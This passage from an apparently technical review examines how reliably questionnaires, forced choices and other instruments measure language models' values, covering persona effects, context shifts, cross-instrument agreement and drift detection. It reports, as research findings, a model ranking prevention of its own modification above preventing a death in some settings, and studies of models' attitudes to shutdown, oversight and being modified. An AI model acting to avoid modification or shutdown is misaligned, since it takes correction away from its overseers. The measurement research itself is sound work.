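Alpha rises from 0 to 0.92 because the researcher has chosen more varied characters, while the error stays at 0.29 points. The format can also raise alpha. If one wording of the answer scale draws higher ratings, every item rises for the simulated respondents who receive that wording, so the items correlate more strongly. Reversed items, where agreement means less of the trait, limit this effect. The Portrait Values Questionnaire has none, because every portrait describes somebody who holds the value,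 so researchers have to rely on centring the scores.

Correlations between values also depend on the persona in the prompt. In people, neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle are positively correlated. Rozen and colleagues tested whether models reproduce this pattern by turning the correlations into a map of the 19 values and measuring its distance from the human map, where zero is a perfect match. At temperature 0, the distance for GPT-4 was 0.92 with plain instructions and 0.23 when the prompt in each run had the model answer as a person who holds one particular value. For Llama 3.1 70B, it fell from 0.61 to 0.10.

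Telling a model to value one thing raised its score for that value most, raised the neighbouring values somewhat less, and lowered those on the opposite side of the circle. In most of the models, the scores followed something close to a sine wave around the circle. Running a model through many different anchors therefore creates the human pattern of correlations, which explains the improvement. This is evidence that the models reproduce how human values fit together, but it doesn't show which of those values a model expresses when nobody assigns it one.

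Even the averages depend on how the personas are defined. On the same questionnaire at temperature 0, GPT-4's centred average for following rules was −0.21 when the personas each held a stated value and +0.48 when they were only names, such as a title and surname. With names, six of the 19 values had the same average, 0.66, probably because GPT-4 gave nearly every persona the top rating on them. Rozen and colleagues conclude that models can simulate a population but that researchers should not treat a model as an individual with one coherent set of priorities.

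Persona runs are still useful for checking whether a reference set can detect change. If a model is told to care about security above all and its security score hardly moves, the items are unlikely to pick up a smaller change caused by an update. Items that do respond to such a blunt instruction might still miss a subtle change.

### The same choice in a news article and a Reddit post

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task without changing the model's identity. They gave five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same pairs of options in five settings. One setting was the bare question. In the other four, the model had to choose A or B to complete a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video blog script it was writing. A line before the question introduced the task, and a line after the options repeated it. The model could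 reason briefly before choosing, and every pair appeared in both orders.

In the first experiment, models compared 15 countries on six questions, such as which has better "vibes" and which is more democratic. The researchers compared the choices in every pair of settings, separately for each model and question, and found significant differences at the 5% level in 37% of the 300 comparisons. For Llama-3.3-70B, 22 of 60 comparisons were significant. When they paraphrased the prompt for the same model, 3 of 30 were significant, and when they changed the temperature, 8 of 150 were. About 5% would be significant by chance, so temperature had no detectable effect. The comparison with paraphrasing is less certain because it rests on 30 tests of one model.

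The gap between the average ranks of richer and poorer countries is a better indication of the size of the effect than the number of significant results. Across the settings, this gap moved by an average of 1.9 places out of 15 on the four subjective questions and 0.4 on the two factual ones. Compared with their own averages, all five models leaned more towards richer countries with the bare question and more towards poorer ones in the video script. A researcher who asks only the bare question is therefore measuring near one end of each model's range. Trhlik and colleagues argue that the bare question is a setting too, because models answered it in a distinct formal, hedging style.

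The second experiment used 50 outcomes like those in Mazeika and colleagues' utility study, including saving a life in a given region, receiving or owing money, protecting animals, a nuclear war and the model's own shutdown. The models chose between the two outcomes in each of the 1,225 possible pairs, ten times in each order and in every setting. The researchers then fitted a utility to each outcome, with "no change" fixed at zero.

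The broad ordering of outcomes was similar across settings. The rankings from any two settings had an average correlation of 0.96, and an outcome moved by an average of 2.5 places out of 50. As with the ipsative correlations above, some of that agreement is easy to achieve, because any sensible respondent would rank a cure for Alzheimer's disease above a nuclear war. For outcomes about human lives in different regions, the average correlation was 0.88, and it was 0.42 for Qwen3-30B in its worst pair of settings.

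Exchange rates between outcomes varied much more. Trhlik and colleagues divided one outcome's utility by another's in each of the five settings, then divided the largest of the five ratios by the smallest. For the median pair of outcomes, the result averaged 2.47 across the models, ranging from 1.69 for Llama-3.1-8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rate between money and a human life varied by a factor of 1.89.

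The factor of 2.47 compares the two most extreme of five settings. Two settings picked at random differed by a factor of about 1.55, which is the better guide to how much a model's result in one setting would differ from its result in another. The two factors are consistent, because the range of five values is normally about twice the average difference between two of them, measured here on a logarithmic scale.

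The ratio of two utilities can change a lot while their order stays the same, because the ratio depends on where zero is. Suppose two outcomes have utilities of 3 and 1, measured from "no change", which gives a ratio of 3. If the model likes "no change" 0.5 more in another setting, the utilities become 2.5 and 0.5 and the ratio becomes 5, but the ranking of the outcomes and the distance between them stay the same. Ratios are especially unstable when the second utility is close to zero, and for the most extreme 5% of pairs they varied by a factor of more than 38 on average.

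Sampling noise also widens the range of five estimates, even if the settings don't differ. The paraphrase and temperature controls in the main analysis concerned the country rankings, so they don't show how much of the 2.47 is noise. Collecting the answers five times in one setting and calculating the same ratio would measure the ratio that noise alone produces.

Some changes in ranking would matter if these utilities were read as a safety test. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a modification of itself above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three settings. But forced choices may exaggerate small leanings. When nine models wrote free text on 100 topics in the five settings, measured emotion and personality differed between settings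 by a median of only 0.3 percentage points.

### After a debate or a long text

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after filling their context with other text. In one set of tests, this text was a ten-round exchange in which two models debated a moral dilemma or a request that raised safety concerns, or one tried to persuade the other. In the other set, a model answered 51 political questions before and after reading up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, or doing its own online research. The table gives the percentage of stated positions that changed. In the persuasion column, the persuading model argued from facts.

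| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 9.5% |

These percentages need to be compared with how often the same model changes its answer when asked twice with nothing in between. That rate could be high in the debates, because the researchers chose safety requests that one model accepted and another refused. A model that gives its usual answer 85% of the time will change 25.5% of its answers by chance, about the same share that Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-OSS-120B changed.

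Noise cannot explain all of these changes, however. With two possible answers, independent draws from an unchanged model differ at most half the time. GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its positions after persuasion, so the arguments must have had an effect. On the political questions, GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its answers after doing research, which puts a rough ceiling on noise. Little of the 13.5% it changed after reading can therefore be noise.

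Reading a text generally moved the models' stated positions towards its politics. The effect was stronger for conservative texts, perhaps because the models started out on the progressive side and had more room to move the other way. Geng and colleagues then hid up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each question. Grok 4 changed its position in 90% of cases after reading the full conservative texts, and in 83% to 90% of cases with those sentences hidden. A text's tone and general outlook therefore seem to matter more than its facts about the question, though this test covered only ten questions and a few books.

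Geng and colleagues also measured behaviour by giving models tasks in which the choice of a tool or action implied a position. After a debate, GPT-5's choices changed in 40.6% of cases, less often than its stated positions. Claude 4 Sonnet's choices changed in 40.0% of cases, considerably more often than its stated positions. Stated positions changed within the first few rounds of persuasion, but behaviour kept changing as the conversation grew longer. A questionnaire given after a short chat could therefore miss part of the effect.

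### Is variation between contexts an error?

If a model has one fixed set of values and the questionnaire is supposed to measure it, any change caused by a persona, a chat or a task is measurement error, like the effect of awkward wording. The chess chat supports this reading most strongly, because an opening move gives no reason to care more or less about tradition. We would not trust a questionnaire for people if its scores depended on a chess chat. The result of hiding the relevant sentences in Geng and colleagues' texts also supports this reading. People who rely on a model to refuse certain requests also need it to refuse them after 40 messages and in any kind of document.

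The other reading, which Trhlik and colleagues favour, is that a model's values depend on the context, so the differences between contexts are part of what a researcher wants to measure. Developers train models on text from people with very different outlooks, and this may not produce a single perspective. The shifts were also systematic, since all five models moved in the same direction in the video script. Users also ask for some context-dependence. For example, a model asked to play Sauron should give different answers from one asked to play Gandalf.

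Neither argument is decisive. A systematic shift need not reflect a value, because models also lean systematically towards the first option, and hardly anybody would call that a moral commitment. On the fixed reading, nobody can say which context reveals the true score. The country rankings show that the bare question has no special status, and an average over contexts depends on which contexts the researcher includes.

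A third possible explanation for some of the differences is that the setting changed the question. A copywriter would probably recommend different countries in a tabloid and a school textbook without having changed her mind about the countries. A model that chooses an option for a Reddit post may likewise be predicting which option such a post would contain. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in preferences from a change in what the model infers the user wants. This may not matter to someone monitoring what a deployed model does, but it matters to someone who wants to attribute values to the model. Persuasion raises a similar problem, since changing one's answer after ten rounds of good arguments isn't a sign of unreliability.

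The most defensible approach is to decide in advance which contexts the score is supposed to cover, and to treat only variation within that range as error. Suppose that a value's score varies between settings with a standard deviation of 0.3 points and that a single run has a sampling error of 0.3. A researcher with 100 runs could spend all of them on the bare question. This measures the score in that setting with an error of only 0.03, but as an estimate of the average over all settings it is off by about 0.30. Spreading the runs over five randomly chosen settings, 20 in each, gives

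error of the average = √(0.3²/5 + 0.3²/100) = 0.14

and an error of 0.07 for each setting separately. The same 100 runs can therefore support a precise claim about one setting or a rougher one about settings in general.

The choice also determines how to build a reference set for detecting drift.

| | One fixed set of values | Values that depend on the context |
|---|---|---|
| Persona and system prompt | none, or one that stays identical before and after the update | every persona and system prompt that matters in use, listed in advance |
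| Earlier conversation | a random sample of unrelated chats, with the same transcripts both times | chats typical of real use, at several lengths |
| Task | a random sample of settings | a fixed list of settings, each with enough repeats of its own |
| Result | the average, with the spread between contexts included in its error | a separate score for each context |
| A change in only one context | weak evidence of drift | drift in that context |

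If an update raises a model's security score by 0.4 points in news articles and lowers it by 0.4 in Reddit posts, the average does not change. A researcher who treats context as error would therefore report no drift, while one who treats it as signal would report two changes.

Conversations need particular care, because an updated model will write its side of a chat differently. If researchers let it do so, as Kovač and colleagues did, a change in score may come from the model or from the changed context. Replaying a saved transcript keeps the context the same, but the new model then answers after replies that the old model wrote. A saved transcript is better for testing whether the model's reaction to a given context has changed. To learn how the model will answer after conversations it has helped to write, researchers have to generate new ones, and enough of them for the differences between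 individual chats to average out.

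## How far different instruments agree about the same model

The comparisons so far changed only one part of an instrument, such as the wording, answer format or context. Researchers also measure preferences with very different procedures, and their conclusions conflict. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and reported coherent preferences. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck offered models points for accepting a stated drawback and found coherent preferences in only 10.4% of the model-category combinations they tested. The two studies also used different models and outcomes, so we can't tell from them what caused the disagreement. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) kept the models and outcomes the same and changed only the instrument.

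### Fifteen outcomes, five instruments

Hung, an independent researcher, collected the answers in 102 minutes during a research sprint in August 2026. The 15 outcomes concern a model's own situation, including shutdown, human oversight, repetitive work and the loss of memory between conversations. They come from research on model welfare, which asks whether AI systems have interests that people should protect. The results may not carry over to general values such as security or benevolence.

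| Instrument | What the model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Picks one of two described outcomes | Utility fitted to many choices |
| Numerical ramp | Collects points while a cost, stated in numbers, rises | Level at which it stops collecting |
| Verbal ramp | Does the same with the cost graded in words | Level at which it stops collecting |
| Exchange rate | States how much of one outcome it would trade for another | Logarithm of the rate |
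| Self-prediction | Predicts its own next forced choice | Utility fitted to many predictions |

Hung asked eight models about every outcome with every instrument, five times each, which should have given 3,000 scores. Hung could not calculate 158 of them, all from Hermes 3.1, Claude Opus 4.8 and Llama 3.1. Hermes 3.1 often ran past the length limit, for example, and Claude Opus 4.8 gave an exchange rate of zero on every scored item. The analysis needs a complete set of scores, so Hung dropped these three models and kept GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The five kinds of score have no common unit, so Hung also rescaled each model's scores on each instrument to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

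### Splitting the error by source

Classical test theory puts everything except the true score into a single error term. Generalisability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, splits that error by source. A researcher varies several conditions in the same study, here which instrument is used and which repeat it is, and estimates how much variance each contributes.

| Source | Variance | Share | Meaning |
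|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.1883 | 17.9% | Some outcomes score higher with every model and instrument |
| Instrument × outcome | 0.3124 | 29.7% | An instrument favours certain outcomes, whichever model answers |
| Model × outcome | 0.0279 | 2.7% | A model's ranking differs from other models' in the same way on every instrument |
| Model × instrument × outcome | 0.1963 | 18.6% | The way a model's ranking differs from other models' changes with the instrument |
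| Residual | 0.3279 | 31.1% | Repeats of the same measurement differ |

The model-by-outcome component is the part that describes a particular model whatever the instrument. The generalisability coefficient compares it with the errors that remain after averaging over i instruments and r repeats:

coefficient = σ²(model × outcome) / [σ²(model × outcome) + σ²(model × instrument × outcome)/i + σ²(residual)/(i × r)]

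For one instrument asked once, and for Hung's five instruments with five repeats, this gives

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963 + 0.3279) = 0.051

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.0393 + 0.0131) = 0.348

Repeating an instrument reduces only the last error term, while adding new instruments reduces both. The same 25 measurements therefore give very different results depending on how a researcher divides them between instruments and repeats.

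| Instruments | Repeats of each | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.35 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.57 |

With a single instrument, the coefficient could not exceed 0.0279/(0.0279 + 0.1963), or 0.12, no matter how many times the instrument was repeated. A coefficient of 0.80 requires the error variance to fall to 0.0070, a quarter of 0.0279. With i instruments and five repeats of each, the error variance is 0.2619/i, so a study would need about 38 instruments.

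The required number of instruments is very uncertain because it depends on a small component estimated from only five models. The estimate is 0.0279, with a standard error of about 0.016 by the usual formula. Moving it by one standard error in either direction changes the requirement to 24 or 88 instruments.

The coefficient also describes only how a model differs from other models. Hung writes that a single-instrument study reproduces about a twentieth of the variance in the profile it reports, but the formula leaves out the ranking that all the models share. A researcher who only wants to know which outcomes one model ranks highest would count the outcome component as true score and the instrument-by-outcome component as error. The coefficient is then 0.21 for one instrument asked once and 0.65 for five instruments asked five times each, though most of that ranking is common to all five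 models.

### How much depends on the instrument

Hung's main estimate is that 87.6% of the model-specific variance changes with the instrument (0.1963/(0.1963 + 0.0279)). Noise in the scores looks like disagreement between instruments, so such estimates are above zero even if the instrument has no effect. Hung therefore simulated 200 studies of the same size in which one fixed profile per model determined the answers on all five instruments. In these simulations, the estimate averaged 27.8%, and 95% of the estimates were below 36.5%. The estimate from the real data stayed between 77.7% and 93.4% when Hung removed single instruments, single models or four outcomes whose scales worked differently.

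Similar instruments agreed more closely. Across the 15 outcomes, averaged over all eight models, forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99 and the two ramps at 0.86. Forced choice correlated at 0.01 with the numerical ramp and −0.29 with the verbal one. The five instruments therefore behave more like three, but the calculation treats them as five independent draws from all possible instruments. A sixth instrument resembling forced choice would probably help less than the calculation predicts.

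Hung scored every instrument so that a higher value meant more willingness to accept the outcome, and expected no negative correlations. Both negative correlations involve the verbal ramp, for which Hung had to write the favourable wording. That wording may be wrong for some outcomes, but the whole instrument is probably not reversed, since flipping its scores would change its correlation with the numerical ramp from 0.86 to −0.86.

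Hung also calculated a coefficient for each outcome separately, using the differences between models as the true variance.

| Outcome | Between models | Model × instrument | Residual | Coefficient, five by five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.223 | 0.894 |
| Criticism | 0.048 | 0.023 | 0.240 | 0.769 |
| Successor model's properties | 0.155 | 0.195 | 0.346 | 0.746 |
| Shutdown | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.295 | 0.305 |
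| Weight deletion | 0 | 0.683 | 0.490 | 0 |

Weight deletion, reduced computing power, leaving a distressing conversation and memory between conversations all had coefficients of zero. For weight deletion, the models differed on individual instruments, but the differences did not persist from one instrument to the next. Hung points out that a zero shows only that these instruments could not separate the models, not that the models were indifferent. The 0.894 for human oversight also needs caution, because it is the highest of 15 estimates and each comes from only five models. Even for that outcome, the coefficient for a single instrument given once would be only 0.36.

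Drift detection can still work when different instruments agree poorly, because it compares scores from one instrument. But low agreement limits what researchers can conclude about a model's preferences from a single instrument.

### Whether choices form one ranking

Fitting a utility to a model's choices assumes that they follow a single ranking, apart from some noise. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* by varying how good an outcome is. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. They took 100 outcomes from the utility study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, which gave a seven-step ladder for each outcome.

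The slides that accompany *Incoherent Values?* include a ladder of outcomes in which a person is happy for ten minutes, ranging from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness of their life. GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between each step and saving one alligator from death. The share of choices favouring the person fell twice as the happiness increased, between steps 3 and 4 and between steps 6 and 7.

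When both options came from the same ladder, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time. This is partly because Ajayi and colleagues kept only ladders that another model, GPT-5.5, could put in the intended order. They then had the models compare every step with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each at temperature 0 and with both option orders. A set of seven win rates passed if the rate never fell from one step to the next. On average, 59.5% of the sets passed.

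| Configuration | Better step chosen within a ladder | Win rates never fall | Significant trend along the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 98.2% | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, reasoning | 99.2% | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 99.4% | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 99.0% | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano, no reasoning | 95.8% | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| GLM-4.5 base model | not measured | 10.1% | 87.4% |
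| Average of all 16 | 97.3% | 59.5% | 77.2% |

The pass rate is a strict measure in some cases and a lenient one in others. A drop in win rate from 95% to 90% counts as a failure, even though the model prefers the ladder outcome both times and its preferences contain no cycle. Sampling noise can also produce reversals. If a model gives independent answers and its true win rates are 50% at one step and 60% at the next, about 21% of samples of 20 would show a reversal. Ajayi and colleagues report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1, so such noise probably explains only some of the failures. The closest curve without reversals also fitted the win rates well, with an average R² of 0.93, so many failures must be small or isolated dips.

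A model passes if its win rate is zero at every step, or if it always picks the first option, so that its win rate stays at half. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate but the flattest curves and the fewest significant trends. The base model, trained only to predict text, had the lowest pass rate and one of the highest rates of significant trends. Ajayi and colleagues scored the base model from its probabilities, which almost never tie, so even a tiny dip counted against it. The test's ranking of models therefore partly reflects how decisive they are.

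Reasoning raised the pass rate by 17 to 33 points in the three GPT-5.4 models, but by 2 to 4 points in Claude Opus 4.6 and Nemotron-3-Super. In GLM-4.5 Hybrid, it lowered the rate from 79.5% to 70.7%. Ajayi and colleagues also found lower pass rates for religion and personal freedom than for life and species, and suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training data. Their set has one ladder on religion, three on personal freedom and four on life and species, too few ladders to support that explanation.

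### Rankings of moral principles

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two one-sentence violations was morally worse. Each violation broke one of seven principles, such as physical care, fairness or loyalty, which gives 21 pairs of principles. They used six groups of violations of decreasing severity and presented every pair in both orders, so each model produced 12 sets of choices. With reasoning switched off, they took the probabilities from the model's first word and compared each set with three standards.

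| Standard | Requirement | Sets that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Single ranking | The likelier choice in every pair agrees with one ranking | 36 of 60 |
| Decisive ranking | The model also makes that choice with probability 0.9 or more | 8 of 60 |
| Mixture of rankings | The model could be drawing a ranking at random for each choice | 13 of 60 |

A single ranking can fit a model's more likely choices even when no mixture of rankings can reproduce how often it makes each choice. For example, a model might always judge X worse than Y and Y worse than Z, but judge X worse than Z only half the time. Its more likely choices fit the worst-to-best ranking X, Y, Z, if a tie counts as agreement. But if the model drew its answers from a mixture of rankings, every ranking it drew would have to put X before Y and Y before Z, so it would always judge X worse than Z.

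Thirty-six of the 60 fit a ranking, which is far better than chance, though Wasson and colleagues stress how weak the structure is. There are 5,040 ways to rank seven principles and 2,097,152 ways to make the 21 two-way choices between them, so random choices would fit a ranking about 0.24% of the time.

Order effects were a bigger problem. Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking or the violations of it in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. In one of Grok's sets, physical care went from first place to sixth. If the prompts listed the principles in a fixed sequence, a model that always picked the first option would produce a ranking with no violations, and the opposite ranking when the order was reversed.

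Averaging each model's 12 sets gave the same ranking for four of the five models, with physical care first and loyalty last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, none of the 12 sets produced this ranking on its own.

| Probability of judging the first worse | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Y against Z | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| X against Z | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
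| Result | cycle | cycle | X, Y, Z |

Wasson and colleagues call the average an artefact. That seems right for averages across severity, because the groups contain different violations and the model might reasonably rank them differently. It is less clear for averages across the two orders, because these cancel a known bias. They combined both kinds of averaging in one step, so their result does not show how much structure would remain after correcting for order alone. Testing the 30 order-balanced sets would separate the effects of the two kinds of averaging.

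### Questionnaires and what models write

People who deploy a model mostly care about what it writes, and questionnaires predict this poorly. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology* (Song, Choi et al., 2025) compared two questionnaires with generated text in eight open models. Its measure of generated text uses a dataset from *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi et al., 2025) of 104 real queries from chatbot conversations and advice forums, each with five responses written by GPT-4o. About 46 people rated how similar each response was to their own thoughts, and the raters also completed the 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. *Value Portrait* linked a response to a value if the response's ratings correlated at 0.3 or more with people's scores for that value.

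Song and colleagues calculated how likely each model was to produce the responses linked to each value, and ranked the ten values by average log-probability. The rankings from the 40-item and 21-item questionnaires were similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.74. The ranking from generated text correlated with them at only 0.31 and 0.28, respectively. For individual models, the correlation between the generated-text and 40-item rankings ranged from −0.08 to 0.72.

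They attribute the gap to how easily a model can guess what a questionnaire item measures. When they asked models whether an item measured a given value, accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 averaged 0.68 for the 40-item questionnaire and 0.10 for the responses to real queries. A model that recognises an item about benevolence can give the answer its training favours. This would explain why the value an item measures accounted for 53% of the variance in questionnaire ratings, compared with 23% expected by chance. In the generated text it accounted for only 4%, which is the chance level.

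The generated-text measure also has weaknesses. Han and colleagues tested 5,200 correlations between responses and values and kept 549. With 46 raters each, about 220 would have passed the threshold even if no response were related to any value. Song and colleagues also describe the threshold as an absolute correlation, so a response that people high in benevolence reject may count as an expression of benevolence. Some queries make all their responses more probable than other queries do, which adds noise. If the generated-text scores had a reliability of 0.3, a perfect relationship with a questionnaire of reliability 0.74 would appear as a correlation of √(0.3 × 0.74), or 0.47. The gap is therefore probably real but smaller than it looks. The measure also scores fixed responses, not text that the model writes freely.

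In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2026) tested models' values using both short choices and free text. The models, all now obsolete, came from five families and had seven to nine billion parameters. In the short version, they chose between two actions in everyday dilemmas. Nair and Wang scored 301 values with an algorithm designed to rate players in team games, treating the values behind the chosen action as the winning team. In the long version, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on the values they preferred most. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and a value scored higher the earlier it appeared.

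The short and long versions agreed only weakly, and Nair and Wang also found weak agreement between long answers with different numbers of arguments. Training the models to follow instructions improved consistency only modestly. Part of the disagreement must be noise, since ten long answers sampled from the same model did not fully agree with one another. The two scoring methods could also give different results for a perfectly consistent model, because one is based on winning a choice and the other on appearing early in a list.

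### A questionnaire written for language models

Questionnaires for people might fail because human traits are the wrong categories for a model. The single-author preprint *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 items about behaviour typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times. Contreras kept 100 statements that formed five scales. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.930 for each scale, and the models' scores correlated at 0.965 or more between runs.

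Contreras then had the models reply to 20 ordinary prompts, five times each. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies for the same five traits.

| Scale | Cronbach's alpha | Correlation of self-report with human ratings | Reliability of the human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.972 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Deference | 0.974 | −0.10 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | 0.936 | −0.14 | 0.62 |
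| Boldness | 0.930 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.940 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

The average correlation between models' self-ratings and people's ratings of them was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Unreliable ratings alone can't explain such a low correlation. For guardedness, a perfect relationship could have produced a correlation of nearly 0.8, but the observed one was slightly negative. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as a little less guarded than average, while people rated it far more guarded. Verbosity is a partial exception, since its correlation of 0.40 is about 70% of the highest that the reliability of its ratings allows, but self-rated verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

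With 25 models, the estimate for each scale is rough, and behaviour was measured on only 20 prompts. The scales also measure conversational habits, not moral values. But the result is hard to attribute to human categories, and it shows that a repeatable measurement may not be valid. A model can describe itself the same way 30 times without behaving as described, just as the Q-sort models that repeated their sorts perfectly did not come close to any human viewpoint.

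The answer format may explain part of the gap. Contreras's 300 items included 60 short scenarios on the same themes as the direct statements, and the models' rankings on the two types were unrelated (average correlation −0.07). This matches Hung's finding that instruments agree only when their formats are similar.

Language models' ratings are also a doubtful check on such scores. Contreras had three models rate the same replies, and on responsiveness their ratings correlated with self-report at 0.53, compared with 0.18 for people's ratings. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.04, uncorrected for multiple tests). If the difference is real, validating a questionnaire against model judges could make it seem better supported than human ratings of the same replies would.

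## How small a change a fixed question set can detect

A single question set, given before and after an update, is enough to look for drift if we know how far its score moves when the model has not changed. Psychologists have the same problem with individual people, such as a patient who fills in a questionnaire before and after treatment, and have a standard method for it.

### The method for people

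The method converts a reliability coefficient into an error in scale points. If the reliability is r, a share 1 − r of the observed variance is error. The standard deviation of that error is the standard error of measurement:

SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

SD is the standard deviation of the observed scores in a group of people. The difference between two sittings has an error of √2 × SEM. If the errors are normally distributed, 95% of unchanged people will differ by less than 1.96 times that amount:

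smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × SEM

Suppose that scores on a six-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.8.

| Retest reliability | SEM | Smallest detectable change | True change detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 1.21 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

Even with a test-retest reliability of 0.7, one person's score has to change by about a quarter of the scale before anyone can rule out chance.

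The last column is larger because the smallest detectable change is a threshold for the observed difference. If someone's true score moves by exactly 1.21 points, the observed difference falls below the threshold half the time, and the test misses the change. Power is the probability of detecting a real change. For 80% power, the true change has to exceed the threshold by another 0.84 standard errors, so the multiplier for the minimum detectable change becomes 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80.

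### Why a coefficient from ranking models misleads

A reliability coefficient from a study that ranked many models is a poor input to these formulas, because reliability coefficients depend heavily on how much the things being ranked differ. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated a model that marks short answers against a ten-point checklist and gets 4.72% of its verdicts wrong, the rate Zhu had measured for Claude Haiku 4.5. The simulated marks had an internal consistency of 0.01 when the answers were all of similar quality and 0.68 when their quality varied widely, although the marker was equally accurate in both cases.

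This dependence cancels out of SD × √(1 − r) when SD and r come from the same group, but not when the standard deviation comes from people and the coefficient from models. A pooled coefficient also gives every model the same error, whereas the GPT model in Huang's study changed 14.4% of its answers on a retest and the Claude models changed 2.5% or less.

A more basic problem is that the error in such a coefficient can include sources of error that stay the same when one model is compared with itself. Suppose a model's tendency to agree adds half a point to all its ratings. If an update raises its true score from 3.2 to 3.6, the researcher observes 3.7 and then 4.1. Both observed scores are too high, but the difference of 0.4 is correct, provided the update did not change the tendency to agree.

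Based on Hung's variance estimates from five instruments, if one instrument is repeated 25 times, a model's score for an outcome has an error of 0.46 standard deviations when the choice of instrument counts as error and 0.11 when it does not. The smallest detectable changes are 1.27 and 0.32 standard deviations, respectively. The larger figure is appropriate for claims about a model's preferences in general, and the smaller one for a before-and-after comparison with the same instrument.

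Calculating the change item by item is the easiest way to remove everything that stays constant. The table shows invented results for five dilemmas, each asked many times.

| Dilemma | Yes rate before | Yes rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.60 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.49 | −0.06 |

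*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard error of a paired average as the standard deviation of the changes divided by the square root of the number of items. Here that is 0.065/√5 ≈ 0.03. Treating the two columns as unrelated sets of dilemmas would give an error of 0.17, almost six times as large, because some dilemmas get far more yes answers than others.

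### Measuring the error directly

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) measures the error of the difference directly instead of using reliability coefficients. This single-author preprint covers two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. It measures dispositions, or stable tendencies in behaviour, such as whether a model declines resources its task does not require (self-interest) or accepts being stopped and modified (oversight). The tests are not value questionnaires, so the numbers are a guide to the likely size of the errors but don't transfer directly.

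Kaplan wrote 30 items for each of the two dispositions, and another model wrote six paraphrases of each item. Every version of a model answered each disposition's 180 prompts twice, and a separate language model labelled each answer as aligned or not. Drift is the difference in the percentage of aligned answers between two versions, calculated by pairing their answers to the same prompt.

To estimate the uncertainty, Kaplan drew 30 items at random from the 30, with replacement. Kaplan kept all the paraphrases of an item together, because answers to paraphrases of one question are not independent. Kaplan then recalculated the drift, repeated the procedure 10,000 times, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

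The null test compares two samples of answers from the same unchanged version, so the true difference is zero. Across 40 versions and settings, the difference in self-interest scores averaged 0.6 percentage points and was typically about 3 points in either direction. If the 3 points are a standard deviation, the average of 40 such differences has a standard error of about 0.5, so 0.6 is not evidence of bias. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 self-interest tests, the number expected by chance, and in 1 of the 40 oversight tests.

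A question set that never detects a change would also pass a null test, so Kaplan trained versions of both models on medical advice to produce changes with a known cause. With reasoning on, the Qwen version trained only on subtly harmful advice gave 12 points fewer aligned self-interest answers than the version trained on correct advice (95% interval 8 to 17).

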